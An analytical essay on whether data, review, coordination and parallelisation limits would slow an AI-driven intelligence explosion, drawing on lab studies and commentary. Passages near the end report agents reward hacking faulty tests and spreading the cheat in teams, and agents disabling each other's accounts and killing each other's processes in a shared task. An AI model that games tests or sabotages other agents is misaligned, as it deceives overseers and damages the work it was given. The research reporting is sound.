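OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the right continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws,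 which relate loss to compute and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

The factor of seven can't be compared with METR's factor of two for Anthropic, because loss and benchmark scores are on different scales. The second series adds another lab, another measure and a test that doesn't depend on choosing benchmarks. The sample of code is fixed, so the improvement can't come from OpenAI's code becoming more predictable as agents write more of it.

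Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same criticism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), while publishing his own company's loss curve. He values loss mainly as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

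The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For now, OpenAI's record is evidence that pretraining sped up, but it doesn't confirm that the finished models are improving faster too.

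The baseline is also a problem, because almost any return to progress in pretraining would look fast after a long plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through post-training. He adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which may have distorted the comparison, and that the company admits its sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

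In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong commenter offers a single explanation for the plateau and the fall. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large run had used. A model known internally as Spud combined those improvements in about March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then catch up by using the compute it had accumulated. On this account, the fall in loss came from people's earlier work and unused chips, and agents needn't have contributed much.

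The dates fit gw's account better than one in which agents started the faster decline in loss. OpenAI's agents didn't work more hours than its researchers until June 2026, and the February and March models depended on research from well before then. Agents could still be responsible for some of the progress since. If gw is right, the decline should soon slow again as the backlog of ideas runs out. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year or more through 2027, without an unusual increase in training compute, a two-year backlog won't be enough to explain it.

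## Could a shortage of data hold progress back?

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, when good text was already scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) says that limits on data quantity and quality were already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It still concludes that a data shortage would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Whether that is right depends on which kind of data a lab runs out of, because agents can produce some kinds in bulk but very little of others.

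### Text for pretraining

A model needs far more text to learn prediction in pretraining than a person ever reads or hears. Forethought estimates that it needs 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a human processes in a lifetime.

Agents can write more text, and might do so by rewording web pages or composing textbooks. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) mixes these two kinds of synthetic text with natural text in its experiments. But rewording adds no facts, and a model's textbook contains only what the model has already learned or can derive. According to Forethought, training on synthetic text alone often works less well than training on a mixture of synthetic and human text.

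Forethought doesn't think a software-only explosion needs more text. Better software means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and a lab can reuse one dataset in every experiment. And with a fixed stock of chips, a lab could train on ten times as much text only if it made the model about ten times smaller.

Measures of algorithmic efficiency usually include gains from better data, and Forethought accepts that these may be a large part of the total. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks they make up most of it, and that purely algorithmic ideas have a weak record when compute stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides, including a finding that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as giving the lab more data, which would make a shortage less likely. If Reed is right, forecasts that extend the past doubling of efficiency every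 eight months depend on labs continuing to find better data.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, each with a way to score the model's attempts. Researchers call a set of such tasks, with its rules and tools, an environment. Agents are well suited to building environments because many problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid is hard, but a short program can check a finished grid.

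*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords and had it write eight environments for each. Each environment was a Python program that generated puzzles at five levels of difficulty, put them into words and checked the answers. One asked for the path across a grid of numbers with the smallest total, and its checker calculated that total itself, so nobody had to supply a solution. Claude then reviewed the environments and revised the faulty ones. The researchers also dropped any whose puzzles didn't get harder for Claude as the level rose. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 remained.

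They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 16,000 of these puzzles. The table compares the result with the original model and with SynLogic, a similar model that learned from a smaller set of hand-written environments.

| Test (score in %) | Original model | SynLogic | ReSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Big-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
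| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.3 | – | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.8 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

The gains in maths are the most interesting, because the training included no maths-specific data. The checkers also mattered. When He and colleagues trained the model on Claude's own solutions instead, the relative improvement on Big-Bench Hard was 4% rather than 14%.

But some of the keywords came from sample problems in Big-Bench Hard, so that test isn't fully independent, and the SynLogic scores come from its developers' own evaluation. Claude was also much stronger than the model it was helping to train. A frontier lab has no stronger model to use, and it needs tasks that are hard for its best one. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that tasks a model generates in a single pass often have convoluted wording but are no harder for a model of similar ability. Its solution is to confirm that a task has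 a checkable answer before writing it, then adjust the difficulty based on the model's results.

The method works for more than puzzles. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 generated environments based on everyday situations. A database in each one records what the agent changes with its tools, so a program can check the outcome. Agents trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks they weren't trained for.

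For harder subjects, labs still rely on experts. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, the head of a company that builds environments for frontier labs says there are too few security specialists to hire. He warns that trying to go too fast will "just produce slop". He has an interest in saying so, but another supplier, Mechanize, gives a similar account, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes one observed weakness in a model. At that rate, ReSyn's 418 much simpler environments would have taken eight years of an engineer's time. Generating data also uses compute, about 20% of a lab's total by some guesses, which leaves less for experiments.

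### Work that no program can score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which experts reviewed two papers written by agents and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers said the experiments were poorly motivated and the contributions weren't new. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

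Two papers are a small sample, and one round of reviews can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. People surveyed for the study had put the chance of at least a weak acceptance at 30%, so the failure wasn't much of a surprise.

In his September essay, Naam argued that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added figures from inside two labs. Naam used extrapolations from benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that models should manage 80% of the time. He found that these estimates were 33 times as long as what OpenAI had measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as what Google had measured.

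Neither result shows that missing data is the cause. An agent can fail at a lab's task because it lacks access to a tool or doesn't know what the team decided last week. But too little practice on scored tasks could produce the same results.

Forethought replies that a lab trying to automate its own research can watch its agents fail and design training to fix those failures. Agents could think for a long time to produce good demonstrations, or write tests and marking criteria for work that has no single right answer. But an environment for practising research judgement needs a good evaluation, and models did badly when Kinniment and colleagues asked them to design evaluations.

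A model trained with a poor grader learns to satisfy the marking criteria instead of doing good work. Reed gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept.

### When a result takes a month

Sometimes even a perfect marking scheme can't give an immediate score, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Suppose a lab wants to know whether people still find a changed assistant useful after 30 days, and each new change depends on the last result. Then

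rounds per year = 365 / (days to observe + days to prepare the next round)

If people need ten days to study each result and prepare the next change, the lab gets through nine rounds a year. If agents do that work instantly, it gets through twelve, and adding more agents cannot raise this further. For comparison, a test that takes ten minutes allows more than 50,000 rounds a year.

Extra agents can still try more versions in each round. If the versions' quality is normally distributed and the lab keeps the best one, the best of 10 is typically 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. So trying a hundred times as many versions only about doubles the progress per round.

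A lab could run more rounds a year if it found an early sign of the final result. If the first three days predicted the result of the whole month, it could run 120 rounds a year. But it would have to keep checking the early sign against full results, since changes that improve the first three days may do nothing for the rest of the month. Better judgement would also help by reducing the number of rounds the lab needs.

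*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the most extreme forecasts, in which growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date, are possible only if the time each round of self-improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A 30-day delay in every round would rule that out, though growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last. Most software tests take much less than a month, so this limit applies only to improvements that depend on slow results.

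### Would an explosion still accelerate?

Forethought argues that data wouldn't stop an explosion once a lab would make as much progress using only its AI as using only its people. It accepts that data shortages might cause significant delay before that point, especially if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly. Frontier labs had not reached that point by late 2026.

After that point, Forethought expects two further difficulties. One is that AI will surpass the best human data. Labs now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples itself, which takes time and compute. This is possible because a person or model can sometimes set and check a problem they couldn't solve, but it is harder than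 copying an expert.

Forethought calls the other problem a "paradigm tax". Models are good at using today's methods partly because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about them. If agents invent a replacement for the Transformer, nobody will have written anything about it, and the agents may be worse at using their own invention than at using the old method. A few AI-written papers won't be enough, because models need so many examples to learn from.

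Forethought argues that data problems slow every step but don't stop each one from being quicker than the last. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make both steps 50% longer, they take six months and then one and a half months, so progress still accelerates.

The arithmetic holds only if the delay is about the same at each step. This example leaves plenty of room for error, because the second step would have to become six times as long to take as much time as the first. But if the steps would otherwise have taken four months and three months, doubling the second step would be enough to remove the acceleration. The argument is therefore strongest for an explosion that would have been very rapid anyway.

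The delay could grow, because tasks get harder to check as they move further beyond what people understand. It could also shrink. Forethought expects that, late in an explosion, training will need about as little data as a person needs to learn, so a short write-up of a new method would be enough to train on.

There is some evidence that passing the human level slows progress only a little. Forethought notes that data in many fields is already close to that level, so a large slowdown should have begun to appear. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models improved faster in 2026, but mostly on measures that a program can score. The paradigm tax remains untested, even in *TasteVal*, where the models relied on methods that people had already written about. Forethought would be surprised if all these data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgement, not the output of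 a model.

### Learning from less data

Forethought's most ambitious claim is that automated researchers would find a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples and also works outside the data centre. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method of learning by playing against itself mastered both games. Engineers developed the Transformer for text and then used it for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. A lab could develop its algorithm on code and maths, test it on unfamiliar games or accounting software, and keep the versions that transfer.

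AlphaZero and the Transformer show that one method can work in many fields, but not that it can do so with little data. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could generate as many practice games as it needed, and Transformers learned about images from large collections of them. People are a better example of learning from little data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars needed, according to the publication Transformer. However, evolution tested brains in the physical world, whereas a lab would test its algorithms mainly on digital tasks. Forethought answers that evolution never selected for skills like string theory, while a lab can measure how well learning transfers to new tasks and select for that.

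Reed's main objection is that learning efficiently from data doesn't help if the data don't exist. For most jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of someone doing the work step by step. He says Claude can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Nobody can collect customers' reactions to a product before it goes on sale.

Forethought suggests recording people at work. Recording a thousand people in each job for four months would produce about 300 years of experience per job. The recordings would teach a lot about daily routines, but none would follow a decision for longer than four months. Many companies would refuse to share their data, at least at first, though Forethought expects competition and exclusive deals to persuade most of them.

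These objections apply less to a lab's own research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones the wider economy needs, and the narrow abilities could grow quickly without the broad ones. A lab can record its code, experiments and discussions, and see the results. Reed still thinks too much of what researchers know is tacit, or depends on studies nobody has run. A lab's records don't show what the experiments it rejected would have found. Agents could run those experiments to learn which choice was better, but they would need chips.

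## Can a lab review, coordinate and use what its agents produce?

A lab would gain little from agents running thousands of experiments if it couldn't check the results, choose among them or combine them. Such organisational bottlenecks come from how people and agents review, decide and coordinate, not from chips or data. Anthropic ran into one early, when the amount of code its typical engineer merged rose eightfold from 2024 and human review couldn't keep up.

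### Reviewing code

In code review, a second engineer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared codebase. Someone who spent an hour a day on this in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read the amount of code proposed in 2026 with the same care. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. The speed of engineering would then be limited by how fast people can read.

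Amdahl's law shows how much a fixed review time can limit the speedup from agents. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and a colleague then reviews the result for an hour. If agents take over the work but the review still takes an hour, the whole process can become at most nine times faster, however fast the agents are.

| Agents' speed | Time for the work | Time with review | Overall speed-up |
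|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 8 hours | 9 hours | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 48 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes | 5 |
| 100 times faster | 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 hour | 9 |

The limit is nine because each hour of review covers eight hours of work. If agents took on 40-hour tasks and the review still took an hour, the limit would be 41. So a lab can raise the limit by giving agents bigger tasks, if a reviewer can judge a week's work in an hour. That may be realistic for a self-contained tool with good tests, but it probably isn't for a change to the code that schedules every training run.

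The table also assumes that a reviewer is free as soon as the agent finishes. In practice there is a queue, and it lengthens steeply as reviewers get busier. If work arrives at random and reviews vary in length around an average of an hour, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average time to approval = 1 hour / (1 − share of reviewer's time in use)

A reviewer who is busy half the time returns work after two working hours on average. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time takes ten hours, and one who is busy 99% of the time takes a hundred. Projects would slow down well before the reviewers ran out of hours.

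Anthropic has responded with an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. A retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Engineers and existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so the test shows how much automated review adds to human review, but not how many bugs would get through if Claude reviewed alone. Even with this reviewer, eight times as much code would cause more than five times as many incidents, assuming that agents made as many mistakes per line as people do and every other check worked as well as before.

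There is some evidence that agents' code isn't worse than people's. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the Korean summary of Anthropic's employment study, the company compared code that agents and people had written for the same employee, in the same month and in the same directory, and found no difference in how often staff later deleted or reverted it. This comparison is fair because it mostly controls for some parts of the codebase being harder than others. But staff revert faulty code only if they notice the fault, and they may notice fewer faults when they read less of the code.

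### Reading everything else

In the study, Wilmers and colleagues found the same shortage of human attention across the whole company. They drew on employment and AI-usage records, measures of output for each kind of job, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' notes on job candidates, and interviews with 17 employees. The published version has only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

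Commits per engineer (a commit is a saved batch of code changes) rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The study also followed 192 engineers who had started using agents regularly and 74 who hadn't. The first group produced much more code after they started, but they chose when to start, and people may take up agents just when they have a lot of code to write.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long each employee would need to read their share of what their department's agents produced in a week. It assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The reading would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Agents there produced about 8.5 million tokens per person,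 enough to occupy ten or eleven full-time readers.

Nobody needs to read all of the agents' output, just as a manager doesn't read every draft a team produces. But if only 5% needs a person's attention, an engineer still has 21 hours of reading a week, which is half the job. If the output then doubles, that share has to fall to 2.5% to keep the reading time the same. A lab near full automation would therefore depend on agents to decide which small part of their own output people should see.

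So far, agents aren't good at judging when to interrupt people. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, thinks they can't tell when an interruption is worth it because they have no good model of what the engineer is doing at the time. Researchers studying human-machine teams identified such a model as a requirement more than twenty years ago. An agent with access to a person's calendar, messages and open files could presumably learn what that person is doing, and agents at Anthropic already watch some employees' email and calendars.

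The long waits for human input slow research only when something else depends on the answer. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an engineer with ten sessions open may prefer to leave eight of them waiting.

Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", which means managing agents instead of using them on the job itself. They write specifications for runs with many agents, build dashboards to monitor them, have one agent review another's output, and give agents performance reviews. From a sample of 2,000 one-line session summaries, an automated classifier put the share of meta-work at 22%, up from 10%. In the infrastructure department it was 29%. These are shares of Claude sessions, so they don't measure the hours people spend on meta-work. Some meta-work also saves more attention than it takes, such as setting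 up an agent to sort requests from other agents every day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's rapid growth explains part of the increase. But meeting time also rose 16% for technical staff who manage nobody, which fits the idea that people are spending more of their time on decisions that agents can't yet make.

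Anthropic has changed its hiring accordingly. Managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. In the short run, this gives the lab more people who can supervise agents. Hochstein worries that it will lead to a shortage of senior engineers in the long run, because they start out as junior ones. An intelligence explosion that took a year or two would be over before that shortage mattered, but a slower acceleration could last long enough to be affected.

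People who supervise agents can also lose track of the work. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A reviewer in that position still takes an hour to approve a change, but reviews it less effectively.

### Choosing ideas and sharing out chips

Agents have made ideas cheap to try, so someone has to choose among far more of them. Anthropic's next-step test, in which Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice. Here the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher chooses well four times out of five. A model that made every decision would then pick a better step in about 29% of cases:

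0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 64% = 29%

Letting the model choose by itself would do more harm than good, at least on the evidence from the spring of 2026. A lab gains more if the model suggests alternatives and the researcher chooses, but this takes up the researcher's attention, which Lambert says runs out quickly. He sees a big gain in moving from handwritten code to one agent, and another in moving from one agent to three or four. Some people can organise 30 or 40 agents a day, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He expects that AI models put in charge of other agents will soon have the same problem.

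Teams compete for chips, so pursuing one team's good idea can prevent another team from running its experiment. Lambert expects people to keep deciding how to allocate chips however good the models get, since a lab also has to raise money, serve customers and commit to a direction. In an earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he argued that labs wouldn't give AI researchers full control over billions of dollars of compute while chips were so scarce. Labs use most of that compute for fairly predictable gains in the next model.

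He also suggested a way to test his view. If a little more research compute could bring extremely rapid progress, labs would put research ahead of serving customers, so a falling share of compute for research would be evidence against an explosion. The test is ambiguous, though, because a lab may need revenue from customers to buy next year's chips, and the compute used by research agents also counts as running models.

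A reader who thinks a software-only explosion is likely commented beneath the essay that the AI researchers in *AI 2027* are better than people at all AI research, including the messy data work that Lambert considers hard to automate. If so, they would presumably also be better at allocating chips, and a lab that left the decision to a committee would waste compute. This is a good answer for the period after full automation, but it assumes that the lab's leaders can recognise when the models have become better than they are.

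The length of the delay depends on how a lab organises its approvals. If a committee meets once a week, a request waits three and a half days on average, and a project that needs ten approvals, one after another, is delayed by five weeks. If each team has a quota of chips that its agents can use as they like, most of that delay disappears. The committee would still decide on the few experiments big enough to displace other work, but those take weeks to run, so a few days' wait matters less.

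### How many researchers can work at once?

A lab that removed every human approval still might not be able to use all its agents. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But a lab that doubles its researchers may not make twice as many discoveries, because both halves could write the same paper, and the second copy would add almost nothing.

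Extra researchers help only if a lab can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology. One example is software that lets a team of agents work on one project. In his model,

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelisation technology can use)

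If a lab has chips for 220,000 agents but can usefully coordinate only 50,000, the other 170,000 add nothing. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, but adding more always helps. Trammell finds this implausible, since no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

He gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. The first is that experiments contain steps that must run in sequence. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the one before, and a follow-up experiment depends on what the first one found. A discovery that takes ten two-day experiments in a row therefore needs at least 20 days. More chips let the lab pursue more discoveries in that time, but only advances such as faster chips make each discovery arrive sooner.

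A lab cannot avoid the sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell shows why with a model of 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure big enough to store them.

The second reason is coordination. A million agents are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across the promising directions. Increasing the number of agents that can work together this way is itself a research problem, with the same limits as any other. The outcome of automation therefore depends on how fast methods for coordinating agents in parallel improve.

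| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The same explosion as in standard models |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no continuing acceleration |

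Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that we can't use past growth rates to predict when it will happen or how fast it will be. Until now, there have usually been more uses for researchers than researchers available, so the past provides little evidence about what happens when a lab suddenly has more than it can use.

Automation could also speed up research in ways other than adding more agents. Each agent could become cleverer, which doesn't require dividing the work further. Agents presumably won't leave to found rival companies. A lab could eventually make its agents more varied than a human team of the same size, though they are much less varied today. Trammell illustrates the value of variety by suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

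The number of agents a lab can use at once is crucial, but researchers have barely studied it. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT (a small open-source language model) more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. Fixing the time matters because improvements also get harder to find over a long project, which could be mistaken for a failure of coordination. The experiment would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. A result for NanoGPT might not transfer to a whole lab, which has many more separate problems to work on. But if a few hundred agents were already too many for one problem, forecasters who assume hundreds of thousands of agents would need to explain what the rest would be doing.

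### What happens when agents form teams

The closest evidence so far comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). In one of its experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, and submitted them to a separate agent that decided whether each was new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

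With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. However, about half of its flaws were outside the main directories that the separate agents had to search, and within those directories the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common. Agents in the team built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and searched where they expected to find the most.

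Finding flaws is an easy case for a large team, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game together in 12 hours. Larger teams got a smaller fraction of their proposed code changes into the game. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980. They completed few of them, because the changes conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

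Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but their agents did this by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players.

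That last result is partly a failure of taste, which better coordination would not have fixed. Labs also rarely need 80 agents on one small program. The experiment is better evidence that coordination is improving. Within a few model generations, agents went from getting in each other's way, to avoiding each other, to sharing files successfully. Trammell's first two cases require this kind of improvement in parallelisation technology, but no one has measured whether it keeps up with the number of agents.

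Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic told a group of agents to work together and each make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents that chose the same project hit similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. For a lab, this means duplicated experiments. It could also make competition for chips worse than it is among human researchers, who can behave badly but don't all think of the same trick at once. In a test with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue, which accepted 117.

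Agents seem to make worse decisions when the relevant facts are split among them than when one agent has them all. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these facts pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of cases, and groups of every other model tested in 17% to 36%.

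People often fail this test in the same way. But a lab that tries thousands of ideas depends on this skill, because the one agent that saw a method fail has to persuade the others. Sharing complete records would avoid the problem for four agents but not for 30,000, because no agent can read everything the others write.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which it gave three agents access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. A lab wouldn't deliberately set up its projects this way, but Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one had locked out the others. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

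Agents can also be more likely to cheat when they work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code to pass it. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated in this way, compared with 33% in the first round in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions.

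The record was still empty in that round, so the agents hadn't learned to cheat from one another. The difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Vaid also reports evidence that cheating spread between agents. From the second round, the record showed teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Agents therefore saw successful cheats marked as accepted and correct code marked as rejected when it failed the faulty test.

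A lab can remove a badly chosen sentence, but it is harder to stop flawed results from spreading, because agents have to see each other's successful work to build on it. If an automated check accepts a result that only looks good, that result appears in the shared record as a success, and other agents may copy it as readily as a real discovery.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert calls a self-improvement loop with frictions like these "lossy self-improvement". Models become central to building their successors, but the more agents and compute a lab applies to a problem, the more it loses to repetition and complexity. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

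He considers the conflicts over compute a small friction. He worries more that a lab with 10,000 agents could hardly direct them all at one problem. He thinks they would propose similar solutions, and that the final limit would be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take.

Lambert also thinks that agents can automate only research that is too narrow. They do well at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. A leading model has to improve on many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the training that follows pretraining lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, where improving one skill can damage another. He remembers similar excitement about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs automatically, when he was a doctoral student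 between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

The comparison with AutoML looks weak by late 2026. AutoML adjusted settings within limits that researchers had chosen, while agents write most of Anthropic's code and lead about a quarter of its research and development. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast also counts against the 2025 essay's prediction of no obvious acceleration. But a single increase in the rate of improvement is consistent with linear progress, and because the share of the increase that came from extra experiment compute is disputed, Lambert's account could still be right.

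Lambert's point about many goals at once is more convincing. A team of agents can easily divide up ten separate benchmarks, but if every change affects all ten, someone has to weigh the gains against the losses. Anthropic's teams of agents did worst on this sort of work, where the parts depend on each other. It is less clear that the limit must be human intuition. Lambert gives good reasons why today's agents lack it, but his argument that they will keep lacking it rests mainly on the size of the search, which is just as large for people.

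### Taking people out of the process

People who expect a fast acceleration argue that a lab can address many of these limits by reorganising around its agents. Trammell partly agrees. New agents can start with the same training and context as existing ones, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. A lab can copy an agent that already knows the project, whereas a human team that takes on ten new people loses weeks explaining it to them. Trammell expects that moving from human to machine research could cause a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can work together.

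Agents can also check each other's work, as they did in the search for security flaws. Competition gives labs a strong reason to let them, because a lab that waits for human approval may fall behind one that doesn't. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. If AI systems build their successors without people, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on compute, or on how quickly more efficient algorithms are found.

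Reviewing only a sample of tasks would remove much of the delay from review. In the earlier example, a task takes eight hours of work and an hour of review. If people reviewed only one task in twenty, the average task would need three minutes of human time, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from 9 to 180. Something else, probably the chips or the length of experiments, would slow the lab down long before it reached that limit. The same approach works for reading, if agents summarise their output well, and for most small decisions about compute. It doesn't shorten a sequence of experiments or stop copies of one model from producing the same idea.

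The price is reliability, and a made-up example shows how large it could be. Suppose 10% of agents' results have a serious fault, human reviewers catch 80% of the faults, and an automated reviewer catches 60%. If the two miss faults independently, together they let through

10% × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8%

of all results with a serious fault. The automated reviewer alone lets through 4%, five times as many. It would do worse still if it shared the blind spots of the agents whose work it reviews, which is likely when they are the same model.

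Such faults build up in research. If a project rests on 50 earlier results, the chance that all of them are sound is 67% with both reviewers and 13% with the automated one alone. The lab would discover some of the faults when later experiments failed, but by then it would have used computing time on those experiments, and it would need more time to trace the cause. Removing review can therefore slow a lab down overall.

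Labs can limit the damage by having people review work where mistakes are expensive, such as before a large training run, and letting agents approve small experiments that are easy to repeat. They could also use a different model as the reviewer, or measure the reviewer's performance by planting known faults in the work. All of this requires knowing which results are risky. An agent that can't tell a minor problem from a serious one isn't ready to decide what a person needs to see. That skill looks easier to train than research judgement, though, because a lab can check afterwards which results caused trouble.

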